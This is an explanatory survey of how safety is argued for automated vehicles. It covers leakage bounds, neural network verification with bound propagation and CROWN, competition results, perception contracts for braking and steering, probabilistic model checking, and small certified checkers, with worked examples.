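| Vehicle dynamics | The brakes deliver at least 5 metres per second squared within a stated delay | Track tests with worn tyres and a full load | Compare requested and measured deceleration |

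An easily overlooked assumption is that the network running in the car is the one the proof covers. Engineers often round a network's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs faster on the car's computer. This slightly changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the original may not hold for the rounded version. The proof tool can also contain errors, which need a separate allowance. If a proof about braking assumes a limit on perception error, called a perception contract, the perception system has to be shown to meet it.

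The environment assumption gives the limits for clear day in metres and lux, but a proof about a network covers a set of images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that boundaries for the whole system don't always match the boundaries in the data that matter to a network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes any model of the operating conditions as an approximation that leaves some permitted situations uncovered. For example, low sun reflected from a wet road can satisfy every limit for clear day and still produce an image outside the set the proof covers.

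### Leakage

Suppose that a share *ℓ* of the encounters counted as proved break at least one assumption. The proof rules out failure in the rest, but in these encounters the function could fail every time. The failure probability in the supposedly proved region is therefore at most

(1 − *ℓ*) × 0 + *ℓ* × 1 = *ℓ*.

If *ℓ* is 1 in 1,000, the clear-day bound rises from zero to 0.001, ten times the target. Clear day makes up 80% of encounters, so it contributes exactly 0.0008 to the overall bound, eight times the target even before counting failures at night or in bad weather. Adding the full *ℓ* to the overall bound instead is simple and slightly cautious.

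If the assessor reserves half the target for leakage, *ℓ* can be at most 0.00005/0.8, or 1 in 16,000. Showing this at 95% confidence would require inspecting about 48,000 recorded clear-day encounters and finding no broken assumptions. That is more than the 29,956 failure-free tests that would support the whole claim without any proof. Checking the assumptions statistically can therefore require more data than the proof saves, unless engineers can establish some of them in another way, such as by comparing software files.

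A better approach is to test what happens when an assumption fails. The calculation above treats every broken assumption as causing a failure, but a smudged lens or slightly weak brakes won't cause one every time. If the function fails in at most a share *f* of encounters with a broken assumption, leakage adds only *ℓ* × *f*. Passing all of 299 simulated encounters of this kind shows at 95% confidence that *f* is below 1 in 100. With *ℓ* at 1 in 1,000, the contribution to the overall bound then falls from 0.0008 to 0.000008. The tests have to reflect the ways assumptions break in practice, and the assessor still needs an upper limit on *ℓ*, but a limit of 1 in 1,000 is much easier to establish than 1 in 16,000. The assessor also has to combine the confidence levels of the separate estimates, as with the encounter rate in the previous section.

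### Checking the proved region at run time

The arithmetic holds even if the car can't tell whether it is in the proved region, because the same braking function operates everywhere. A run-time check is still useful because it lets the operator measure leakage and the car respond. Outside the proved region but within the ODD, the car can continue, relying on the test evidence, perhaps at a lower speed. Outside the ODD, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. Khastgir requires monitoring of the operating conditions, and ISO also calls for objective boundaries and a fallback manoeuvre.

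The check also needs evidence. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, set out an argument for automated trucks that are not allowed to drive in heavy snowfall. The truck has to measure the snowfall correctly, recognise that it has left its permitted conditions, and carry out the manoeuvre. They propose tracking how often the system misses snowfall. If it does so too often, the operator may need to change the sensors or restrict the permitted conditions, since a truck that fails to detect heavy snow will keep driving in weather it can't handle.

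Ruchkin and colleagues give each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds. If safety depends on all the assumptions, multiplying the estimates gives an overall probability, provided they are independent. For example, four estimates of 99% give about 96%. In trials with a simulated car on a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones. These percentages are useful for deciding when to slow down, but they fall far short of showing leakage of 1 in 16,000.

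Missing a broken assumption is more serious than raising a false alarm. If 1 in 100 clear-day encounters breaks an assumption and the monitor misses a tenth of them, leakage is 1 in 1,000, which in the worst case makes the clear-day failure rate ten times the target. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of good clear-day encounters, the proved weight falls from 80% to 76%, and the rest must rely on tests. Too many false alarms would also make the car slow down or stop unnecessarily, which creates other risks. Where possible, a monitor should use different sensors from the function it monitors, because a dirty camera can both hide a pedestrian and prevent the software from noticing the dirt.

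*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that a vehicle near a limit could cross it many times without detecting the change. Separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering the proved region can help. For example, the car could leave the region when visibility falls below 1,610 metres and re-enter it only when visibility exceeds 2,000 metres.

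Mislabelled encounters also distort the records that engineers use later. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving results from clear days into the records for other situations, and found that the sparsest records changed the most. In their data, if the labelling software put 1% of the people from clear daytime images into the record for fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated detection rate for that fog would rise from 0.25 to about 0.5.

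## Proving a property of the perception network

The running example assumes a proof that the braking function works correctly on a clear day. Such a proof would have to include the perception network. The usual method for networks is bound propagation, which works with ranges of inputs instead of single inputs. For a network with two neurons, the calculation fits on half a page.

### A proof by hand

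The network has one input, *s*, which runs from 0 to 1 and could stand for the strength of fog in an image. Its neurons, A and B, both use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is their sum:

output = A + B, where A = ReLU(2*s* − 1) and B = ReLU(1 − *s*).

Suppose the output measures an error that must stay below 1.3. Tests at *s* = 0, 0.5 and 1 give outputs of 1, 0.5 and 1. The true maximum is 1, but tests alone can't establish this because they don't cover the values in between.

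Bound propagation handles all values of *s* together. As *s* goes from 0 to 1, 2*s* − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so A lies between 0 and 1. B also lies between 0 and 1, so the output can't exceed 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.3. It adds the highest values of A and B, which can't occur together because A reaches 1 only at *s* = 1 and B only at *s* = 0.

Cutting the range of *s* into equal pieces and bounding each piece separately reduces this error:

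| Number of pieces | Bound on the output in each piece | Bound for the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1; 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1; 0.75; 1; 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the last of the four pieces, *s* is at least 0.75, so B is at most 0.25 and the output is at most 1.25. The upper bounds on the other pieces are smaller, so the output stays below 1.3 for every *s* from 0 to 1, which completes the proof. With *k* pieces the bound is 1 + 1/*k*, which approaches the true maximum as *k* grows. The bound can be too high but never too low, so a failed proof does not show that the property is false. If the limit had been 1.2, for example, the proof would have failed with four pieces but succeeded with eight.

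### Straight-line bounds and branching

CROWN, the method that Ghalan and colleagues applied to their steering networks, gets a tighter bound from each piece by carrying straight-line formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, and for neuron A this line works out as A ≤ *s*. The input to B is never negative, so B is exactly 1 − *s*. Adding the two gives

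output ≤ *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1.

The *s* cancels, and one calculation gives the exact maximum without cutting. In a large network, the gaps between curves and lines add up from layer to layer, so the bound becomes loose again.

For a lower bound, the line under the ReLU curve can have any slope from 0 to 1. If neuron A's line has a slope of 0 or 1, the lower bound on the output is only 0, while a slope of ½ gives 0.5, the exact minimum. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically.

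If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem, set aside the parts it has settled and split the rest again, a procedure called branch and bound. In the two-piece calculation above, the left half already has a bound of 1, so only the right half needs to be split again. Many tools also search for counterexamples during this process.

Cutting the input range works well when the input consists of a few numbers. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and halving the range of each would create 2¹²²⁸⁸ pieces. A verifier can instead split on whether a neuron is on or off. In the small network, the output is 1 − *s* when A is off and *s* when A is on. Both cases are straight lines with a maximum of 1. But the number of cases can double with every neuron whose state isn't fixed, so 100 such neurons could produce about 10³⁰ cases. *The 6th International Verification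 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a tool that can split the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ones.

### Proofs about given images

A verifier can't prove that the network detects every pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Researchers instead start from images that people have already labelled, and use the labels in place of a definition. For each image, they define a set of altered versions and prove that the network's answer stays acceptable for the whole set.

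Ladner and colleagues include a small object detector among their test problems. It predicts 845 boxes for each 52-by-52-pixel image. The property requires at least one box to keep reporting the same object, with enough confidence, under any pixel changes within a set limit. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems and neither proved nor disproved it for the other six.

A proof of this kind covers one image and its altered versions. An image of a different person on a different street needs its own proof, so proofs for individual images don't prove the property for a whole region such as "clear day". They do make each test stronger, because the test then covers the altered versions as well as the original image. If a verifier succeeded on all of 3,000 randomly chosen clear-day images, an assessor could conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail on at most about 1 in 1,000 such images.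 That conclusion is again statistical and depends on how well the sample represents clear days.

One group of competition problems comes closer to a specification. A generator network takes five numbers, the distance to a vehicle and four others that vary the surroundings, and produces a road image. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to match the chosen distance within a margin, which is roughly what a braking function needs. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples for 12. A proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real street may not look like any of them.

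### Small pixel changes and physical disturbances

The most common set of altered images contains every image made by changing each pixel value independently by up to a fixed amount, such as one step on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this set contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, all of which look the same to a person. Dusk or a tilted camera changes the values together and by much more. If an engineer widened the set enough to include a night image, it would also include images that no camera can form, as Ghalan and colleagues point out. The network would probably fail on some of those, so the proof would fail too.

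Describing the physical cause of an image change usually takes far fewer numbers than describing the change in each pixel. A change in brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, so the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands, as in the proof by hand.

Camera motion also has few unknowns, but each pixel's value changes with it in a complicated way. As the camera turns, a pixel might go from the black edge of a sign to its white centre and then to the grey background. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for these changes when the scene is flat. For each pixel and camera angle, a formula gives the matching point in the original image, and the program interpolates between the pixels around that point. Using a sample of angles, the program then fits straight lines above and below the curve of pixel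 value against angle.

The curve might still cross a line between two sampled angles. To rule this out, the researchers calculate a limit on how fast the curve can change. Suppose the gap between the curve and the line can't change by more than 2 units per degree, and the program samples every 0.1 degrees. If the curve just touches the line at two neighbouring samples, it can cross the line by at most 0.1 units between them. Moving the line by that amount makes it a valid bound, which the verifier can pass through the network.

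Durand and colleagues could certify their networks on only a minority of images. For a sideways camera turn of up to 5 degrees, they certified 25% of the images of handwritten digits and 7% of small photographs of everyday objects. They certified no traffic-sign image for any of the six camera motions they tried, but 178 of those attempts ran out of time, so their results are unknown. A network used to show pilots whether a runway is visible passed on 16% of images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres, and on 1% when the camera could turn by 1 degree.

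The formulas for a moving camera assume a flat scene, which suits road markings and signs. A pedestrian stands in front of a background, and a camera that moves sideways reveals parts of the background that the original image doesn't contain. If the camera only rotates about its own centre, the formulas hold for any scene. The method could therefore cover a slightly rotated camera in the pedestrian example, but not a camera in a new position.

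The competition has its own indoor camera-motion problems, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 out of 100. But the camera in these problems moves by about 10 micrometres, a fraction of the width of a hair, or turns by about 0.00025 degrees.

### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Weather is harder to reduce to a formula, which is why Ghalan and colleagues blended pairs of images instead. They used the driving simulator CARLA, since a real drive can't supply a clear and a foggy image from exactly the same position. At each position *p*, the altered image is

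*x*ₚ(*s*) = clear image + *s* × (degraded image − clear image),

where *s* runs from 0 to 1. They trained two networks for a highway and two for a city road. On each road, one network learned from clear images only and the other from clear, fog, night and low-sun images. All four are small imitations of larger networks that had learned to copy a conventional steering program.

The verifier checked 133 positions on the city road, about 14 metres apart. At each position it cut the range of *s* into 16 pieces and bounded each piece with CROWN. Bounding all 2,128 pieces for one network in one condition took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Driving every combination of ten strengths at each position would take 10¹³³ laps.

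The researchers also had to decide how much steering error is too much. The lane leaves 0.668 metres on each side of the car. A constant steering error Δ*δ* turns the car further and further off its heading, so after *T* seconds it has moved sideways by approximately

*y* = *v*²*T*²Δ*δ* / (2*L*),

where *v* is the speed and *L* the distance between the axles. At 20 miles per hour, with *L* = 3.005 metres and *T* = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. This is the tolerance. At each position, the verifier bounds how far the blended image can move the steering from the angle the same network chooses on the clear image. It then averages these deviations over the lap and certifies the network if the average can't exceed the tolerance.

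The researchers also drove three laps for each network in each condition:

| Network | Neurons | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | 5,152 | Stayed in lane; certified | Left lane; refused | Left lane; refused |
| Highway, all four conditions | 15,456 | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified | Stayed in lane; certified |
| City road, clear images only | 50,944 | Left lane; refused | Left lane; refused | Left lane; refused |
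| City road, all four conditions | 101,888 | Stayed in lane; refused | Stayed in lane; refused | Stayed in lane; certified |

The verification result matched the driving result in ten of the twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. In the other two cases, the verifier rejected a network that stayed in its lane.

The table omits clear conditions because a certificate for them would be meaningless. The verifier measures deviation from the network's own output on the clear image, so in clear conditions the deviation is zero by definition, even if the steering is wrong. This method therefore can't supply the clear-day proof that the running example assumes. It can show that fog or darkness doesn't change the steering much, but engineers still have to test whether the steering was right on the clear image.

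The hidden failures at intermediate strengths occurred only on the city road, where the network trained on clear images exceeded the tolerance at a fog blend of 0.41 and a low-sun blend of 0.60. On the highway, no intermediate strength was worse than the full condition. A peak in the middle of a blend is not unusual for a ReLU network, because its output along the blend consists of straight pieces that can rise and then fall. For example, if the network in the hand proof returned 1.5 − A − B instead, its output would be 0.5 at both ends and 1 in the middle.

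### Weaknesses in the steering result

Averaging the error over a lap can hide a dangerous stretch of road. The positions are 1.6 seconds apart, so by the researchers' formula an error well above the tolerance at two neighbouring positions could take the car out of its lane. If the error were ten times the tolerance at those two positions and zero at the other 131, the average would be 0.15 of the tolerance, and the verifier would certify the network. Errors to the left and right also cancel in the average. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging each network by its worst position, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly.

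The certificate therefore doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane, and the link between the two rests on the twelve comparisons in the table. But on the city road, the network drifted further in low sun, where it was certified, than in fog or at night, where it was not. It drifted by 67 centimetres in low sun, which was all the room it had, by 59 in fog and by 30 at night. For pedestrian braking, an average would be no use, since detecting 132 people doesn't make up for missing one.

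The researchers also chose the 1.85 seconds from driving data, by looking at how much steering error made cars leave their lane on the highway, so the good agreement there partly results from that choice. The city road is a fairer test because they reused the same value. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of this time, so at 1.5 seconds, roughly a driver's reaction time to a surprise, it would be about 1.5 times as large. The highway verdicts would stay the same, but on the city road the worst single blend with fog would fall from 1.01 to 0.66 of the tolerance. The worst blend with low sun would fall from 1.87 to 1.23, which is still above the tolerance.

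The failures at intermediate strengths remain unconfirmed because nobody has driven the car at those strengths. The researchers suggest that these failures explain why the car left its lane in fog and low sun. But the car drove those laps at full strength, a blend of 1, where the calculated errors were well within the tolerance, so a problem at a blend of 0.60 can't explain why it left its lane. More likely, the average hid errors on part of the lap, or the car began to drift and its camera then recorded images from positions that the verifier had never checked.

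A half-and-half blend of a clear image and a full-fog image also doesn't match fog of half the density. In the standard formula, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance, and grey haze replaces the rest. Suppose that in full fog a near object keeps 80% of its light and a distant one 10%. In fog half as dense they would keep 89% and 32%, but in the blend they keep 90% and 55%. The blend therefore shows the distant object much too clearly, which for pedestrian detection is a worse error than showing it too faintly. Ghalan and colleagues tried the standard formula, and it reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly well. However, the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the formula.

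Both mismatches in the table arise because the strength can vary arbitrarily from one position to the next within the set. For fog and for night, the researchers found a pattern of strengths that pushes the average error to about 1.2 times the tolerance. The network really produces these errors, so a more precise verifier would not certify either condition. However, they found no single strength for the whole road that exceeded the tolerance. A set in which the strength changes only gradually would be more realistic, but the present calculation is fast because the verifier treats each position separately, which it could no longer do. In a safety case, any condition the verifier did not certify would have to be covered by testing instead of proof.

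### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part, by proof or counterexample. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The results for α,β-CROWN vary widely with the type of problem:

| Problem | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
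|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, five input numbers | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, with a small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, with the VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

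The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN proved every property for it, but some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. Vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with each other, were much harder to verify, though they are a tiny fraction of the size. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The table also isn't a fair sample of ordinary images, because the people who set the photograph problems left out most of the easy ones.

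Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report on one such network for a standard set of photographs in ten classes, where ordinary networks get well over 90% right. It classified 57% of the unaltered images correctly. When every pixel value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, a verifier could guarantee the right answer for only 35%. A network's structure also affects how easy it is to verify. Ghalan and colleagues found that, for the same number of neurons, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower ones, so they built a shallow network with wide layers.

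In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) describe a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or person. They constrain each layer so that a small change in the image can cause only a small change in the output, which makes a separate verifier unnecessary. On images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the size a car's camera produces, they guarantee that 81.8% of the pixels keep the correct class, and the calculation takes about a tenth of a second.

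If the permitted change were spread evenly over the image, it would alter each value by only about a seventieth of one brightness step. The percentage also counts all pixels equally. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall covers at most 0.4% of such an image, so the guarantee would still hold if the network missed every pedestrian in it. Massena and colleagues can calculate a separate guarantee for a single class, which would be the relevant one for braking. They demonstrate it on medical images, where at the same level of change they could guarantee only that the network misses at most 61% of polyp pixels.

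A braking function also needs to know where the pedestrian is. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) prove bounds on the position errors of a network that marks 23 points on a parked aircraft. A standard calculation then uses these points to find the aircraft's position relative to the camera. The network has about 657,000 parameters and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. They pasted people and vehicles into the images, and their verifier covered every blend of the original image with up to four altered copies. The verifier bounds the errors of all 23 points jointly because the calculated position depends on all of them.

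With one added object that didn't overlap the aircraft, Luo and Liu proved 199 of 200 cases. An earlier method that checked each point separately proved 95. When four objects overlapped the aircraft, the new method proved 65 of 126. These results allow position errors of 4 metres along two axes and 20 metres along the third, and 10 degrees of rotation. A car at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to brake, so a 20-metre error in the distance to a pedestrian could exceed the whole braking distance. With all the tolerances cut to a tenth, the verifier proved only 10 of 97 cases, even with a single object that didn't overlap the aircraft. Random tests, 100 per case, found no failure in 86 of the 97, so the network may well be accurate enough on most of these images even though the verifier can't prove it.

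## Joining the perception result to a proof about braking and steering

A bound on perception error doesn't by itself show that the car will stop. Whether a 2-metre error in a pedestrian's position matters depends on the car's speed, the delay before the brakes act and the grip of the road. Engineers have established proof methods for these questions of physics and ordinary software. They can therefore state how much perception error the car can tolerate, prove that the car is safe within that limit, and separately prove or test that perception stays within it.

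### Perception contracts

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) writes each statement as a triple ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩, meaning that component *M* has property *P* as long as the rest of the system satisfies assumption *A*. For pedestrian braking, *M* is the braking controller together with the car's physics, *P* is "the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian", and *A* is a limit on perception error. Once the triple is proved, someone still has to show that the perception system satisfies *A*.

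*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines this limit, the perception contract, with two conditions. Let *R* be a set of situations from which the car can still avoid a collision. For each true situation *x* in *R*, let *C*(*x*) be the set of perception reports that the contract allows.

- Correctness: for every *x* in *R*, if the controller acts on any report in *C*(*x*), the car is still in *R* one time step later.
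- Conformance: for every *x* in *R*, in all the weather and light that the contract covers, the perception system's report is in *C*(*x*).

If both conditions hold, a car that starts in *R* never leaves it, because the same argument applies at every step. Correctness involves only the controller and the physics, so engineers can prove it. Conformance compares the report with the pedestrian's true position, which isn't in the image, so researchers check it on labelled data.

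A contract that permits larger errors is easier for the perception system to meet, but the controller must then keep the car safe despite those errors. Mitra and colleagues describe how researchers handled this tradeoff for lane keeping in simulated vehicles. A program searches the contracts that pass the correctness proof for the one that agrees with the most recorded perception data. This gives a proof that the car stays in its lane whenever perception meets the contract, and a measurement of how often perception meets it. The permitted error can also vary with the situation, so it might be larger when the car is in the middle of its lane than when it is near the edge.

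The same idea can be used to find the environments in which a system is safe. For automated aircraft landing, researchers started with a wide range of lighting and narrowed it until they found a contract that met both conditions. This gave them the ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the landing system was safe, as far as their data could show.

### The stopping distance as a contract

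Suppose the car in the running example travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and half a second passes between the perception report and the moment the brakes take hold. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the car needs

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. The delay alone uses 7.5 metres. The rest depends on the road, with illustrative decelerations here:

| Road | Deceleration | Braking distance | Total stopping distance | Speed at which 26 m would be enough |
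|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 19 m | 26 m | 15 m/s |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 28 m | 36 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Snow | 2 m/s² | 56 m | 64 m | 9.3 m/s |

The contract then requires the perception system to report every pedestrian in the path before the car is closer than the stopping distance. It can also allow for errors in the reported distance. On snow, where the stopping distance is 64 metres, a pedestrian at that distance may be reported as 67 metres away if reported distances can be up to 5% too long, so the controller has to start braking at a reported 67 metres.

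On snow the car has to detect the pedestrian almost two and a half times as far away as on a dry road. At that distance the pedestrian covers about a sixth as many pixels in the camera image, and falling snow hides some of them. The contract is therefore strictest in weather where detectors already miss more people. A car that knows the road is slippery could bring the required distance back to 26 metres by slowing to 9.3 metres per second, but a car that applies the dry-road contract on snow has no guarantee.

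### Testing the contract instead of the car

Once the braking half is proved, testers can check whether the perception system reported each pedestrian in time, instead of whether the car hit anybody. They can do this with recorded sensor data, by replaying it through the current software and comparing the software's reports with the pedestrian's true position. Replayed traffic can't react to the car. This is a weakness in most tests, but it matters little here because the contract covers only the approach, before the car brakes. If engineers later fit better brakes, they can score the same reports against a shorter distance.

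A breach of the contract does not always lead to a collision. If the system reports a pedestrian at 24 metres instead of 26, that person may have walked out of the path before the car arrives, or the tyres may grip better than the proof assumed. The breach rate is therefore a conservative upper limit on the failure rate. Counting breaches instead of failures is safe for the public, but it makes a test that allows none harder to pass. Suppose the function fails in 1 of 100,000 encounters, a tenth of the target, and one breach in five leads to a failure. The function then has about a 74% chance of passing all 29,956 tests if testers count failures, but a 22% chance if they count breaches, which happen in 1 of 20,000 encounters.

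When most breaches are harmless, the assessor can separately bound how often breaches happen and how often a breach leads to a failure. Engineers can measure the second rate in simulation by feeding late or missing reports to the braking controller. If 17 breaches all end without a failure, then at 97.5% confidence fewer than one breach in five is harmful. To meet the target of one failure in 10,000 encounters, the contract then has to hold in all but 1 of 2,000 encounters. Showing that at 97.5% confidence takes 7,376 encounters without a breach, and the combined confidence in the two bounds is at least 95%.

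This saving depends on simulating the different kinds of breach in realistic proportions. A report that comes 2 metres late may do no harm, whereas a pedestrian the system never reports will almost certainly be hit if they stay in the path. A good perception system produces few real breaches, so engineers would have to guess these proportions, and an optimistic guess would invalidate the calculation.

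### Using the contract while driving

The contract specifies which reports are permitted for a known true situation, but a moving car has only the report. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract by estimating, for each report, the set of true situations that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest of them. For example, if a report of "40 metres" in fog could mean that the car ahead is anywhere from 28 to 45 metres away, the controller would act as if it were 28 metres away.

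They tested this on simulated cruise control in several kinds of weather, with existing networks that detect vehicles and lane lines. In 45 scenarios the original system had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept 33 of them safe (73%), and those runs took 2.8% longer on average. The 45 scenarios were selected because the original system failed in them, so 73% isn't a general safety rate.

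Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to incomplete conformance. They had trained another neural network to estimate the set of situations the car might be in, and sometimes the actual situation wasn't in that set. The car can still crash even if the reasoning about control is sound, because that reasoning starts from a limit learned from data.

### Probabilities from a confusion matrix

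Researchers can also describe perception by probabilities, instead of by a contract that is either kept or broken. They use a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a network gave each answer in each true situation. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, using a network that estimates its distance from the centre line. The researchers divided the possible positions into a limited number of states and used the matrix to calculate the probability of each estimate in each state. They combined these probabilities with the controller and the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computed the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway.

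The matrix entries are estimated from a finite dataset, so the study also computed confidence intervals for them and carried these through to the final probability. The intervals matter because errors in the matrix compound over repeated detection attempts. Suppose a braking system makes four attempts to detect a pedestrian before the car reaches the stopping distance, and the detector missed 10 of 100 pedestrians in the test data. If the attempts are independent, the chance of four misses is 0.1⁴, or exactly the target of 0.0001. But the test data are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 16.4% at 95% confidence, and 0.164⁴ is about seven times the target.

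Whether the looks are independent matters even more, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. If every miss is followed by another miss half the time, the chance of four misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125, which is 125 times the target. Mitra and colleagues note that many of these methods treat each image separately, and they list models that account for time as future work. For pedestrian braking, it would be safer to count whole approaches than to multiply single-frame probabilities.

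A later study of the same taxiing problem produced a safety guarantee that isn't probabilistic. The researchers left out the camera and the network and allowed any estimate. A program then derived the weakest condition on the sequence of estimates that would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. Engineers can use this condition as a requirement when they train a network, or monitor whether it holds during operation.

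*Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that uses a kind of division to calculate what the object detector has to achieve, given a contract for the whole vehicle and another for its controller. In the paper's example, a car approaches a crossing that may contain a pedestrian, another object or nothing. The user can also specify a minimum probability of safety instead of requiring perfect safety. In the braking example, if the vehicle is allowed to fail in 10 of 100,000 encounters and weak brakes account for 2 of those failures, perception may breach its contract in at most 8 encounters.

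### Proving the control software

The correctness proof covers a mathematical controller, but the car runs a program that may contain mistakes. In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) verify the program itself. Their method, CoCoSaFe, covers lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Neither controller can guarantee safety alone, because no steering can keep a car in its lane if it takes a bend too fast. The method therefore gives each controller a contract that states what it may assume about the other, so each can be verified separately.

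For each controller, engineers compute a set of states from which suitable commands can keep the vehicle safe forever. They then need to show only that, from any state in the set, the controller's next command leads to a state that is also in the set. A tool called a bounded model checker checks the program for this single step. Earlier methods followed the program over many steps, and their running time generally grew exponentially with the number of steps. Computing the safe set can also be slow, but engineers do it separately from checking the code.

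If the controller is a neural network, they split the work again, using the model checker for the code that loads and runs the network and a dedicated verifier for the network itself. They applied the method to seven types of controller, including neural networks, and could prove or disprove safety within minutes on an ordinary workstation. The controllers work from quantities such as speed and distance, not from images, so they are far easier to verify than a pedestrian detector. The proofs therefore cover only the control half of the argument, and a perception contract is still needed.

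Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, join a perception result to a proof about braking for a simplified emergency braking system that follows another car. The system uses the median of the readings from three distance sensors: a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a metre, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because the median of three numbers always lies within the range of any two of them. Vin and colleagues proved this in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

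Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated situations, so all the simulation time could go to the other 65%. After eight hours, combining the proof with testing showed that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system without the proof. Both figures are far below the 99.99% in the running example. The analysis also assumed that full braking slows the car as expected with a probability of at least 99%, so no amount of perception testing could have raised the result above 99%. The laser's guarantee does not hold in rain and snow, which leaves only one guaranteed sensor and makes the argument about the median useless.

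Writing the proofs for the braking system by hand took a long time. For a drone of similar complexity, Vin and colleagues used the AI tool Claude Code to write the proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI can't produce a false certificate, but Lean can't detect that a sensor's guarantee is wrong.

### Proving a small checker instead of the network

Another option is to add a small checker that can veto the car's decisions, and to prove only the checker, not the perception network. If the checker is correct and its sensors work, the network's mistakes can't cause the type of collision that the checker guards against.

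Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, point out why this is difficult. A checker that interprets lidar data has to distinguish snowflakes from obstacles, and software that does this well may be too complicated to verify. In their design, the main software does the filtering and then gives the checker a certificate, a selection of lidar points as evidence that the lane ahead is clear. Each point shows that nothing blocked the laser beam on its way there. The checker verifies that

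- every point lies beyond the stopping distance;
- the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from top to bottom;
- neighbouring points are no further apart than a fixed gap.

An object larger than the gap and closer than the stopping distance would have blocked at least one of these beams, and its point would have been too close. The main software can't hide an obstacle by leaving out its points, since that would create a gap. The sensor would sign each point cryptographically to prevent the main software from adding false ones, although the experimental car did not yet do this.

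The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produces the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the checker's code implements the rules, and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for rows of up to about 100 points. They then tried the system on a one-tenth-scale model car. The checker accepted the certificate when they used paper confetti as snow. They also used plastic cables as fallen branches and caused the main software to misclassify them as snow, and the checker rejected the certificate. These demonstrations didn't measure a failure rate.

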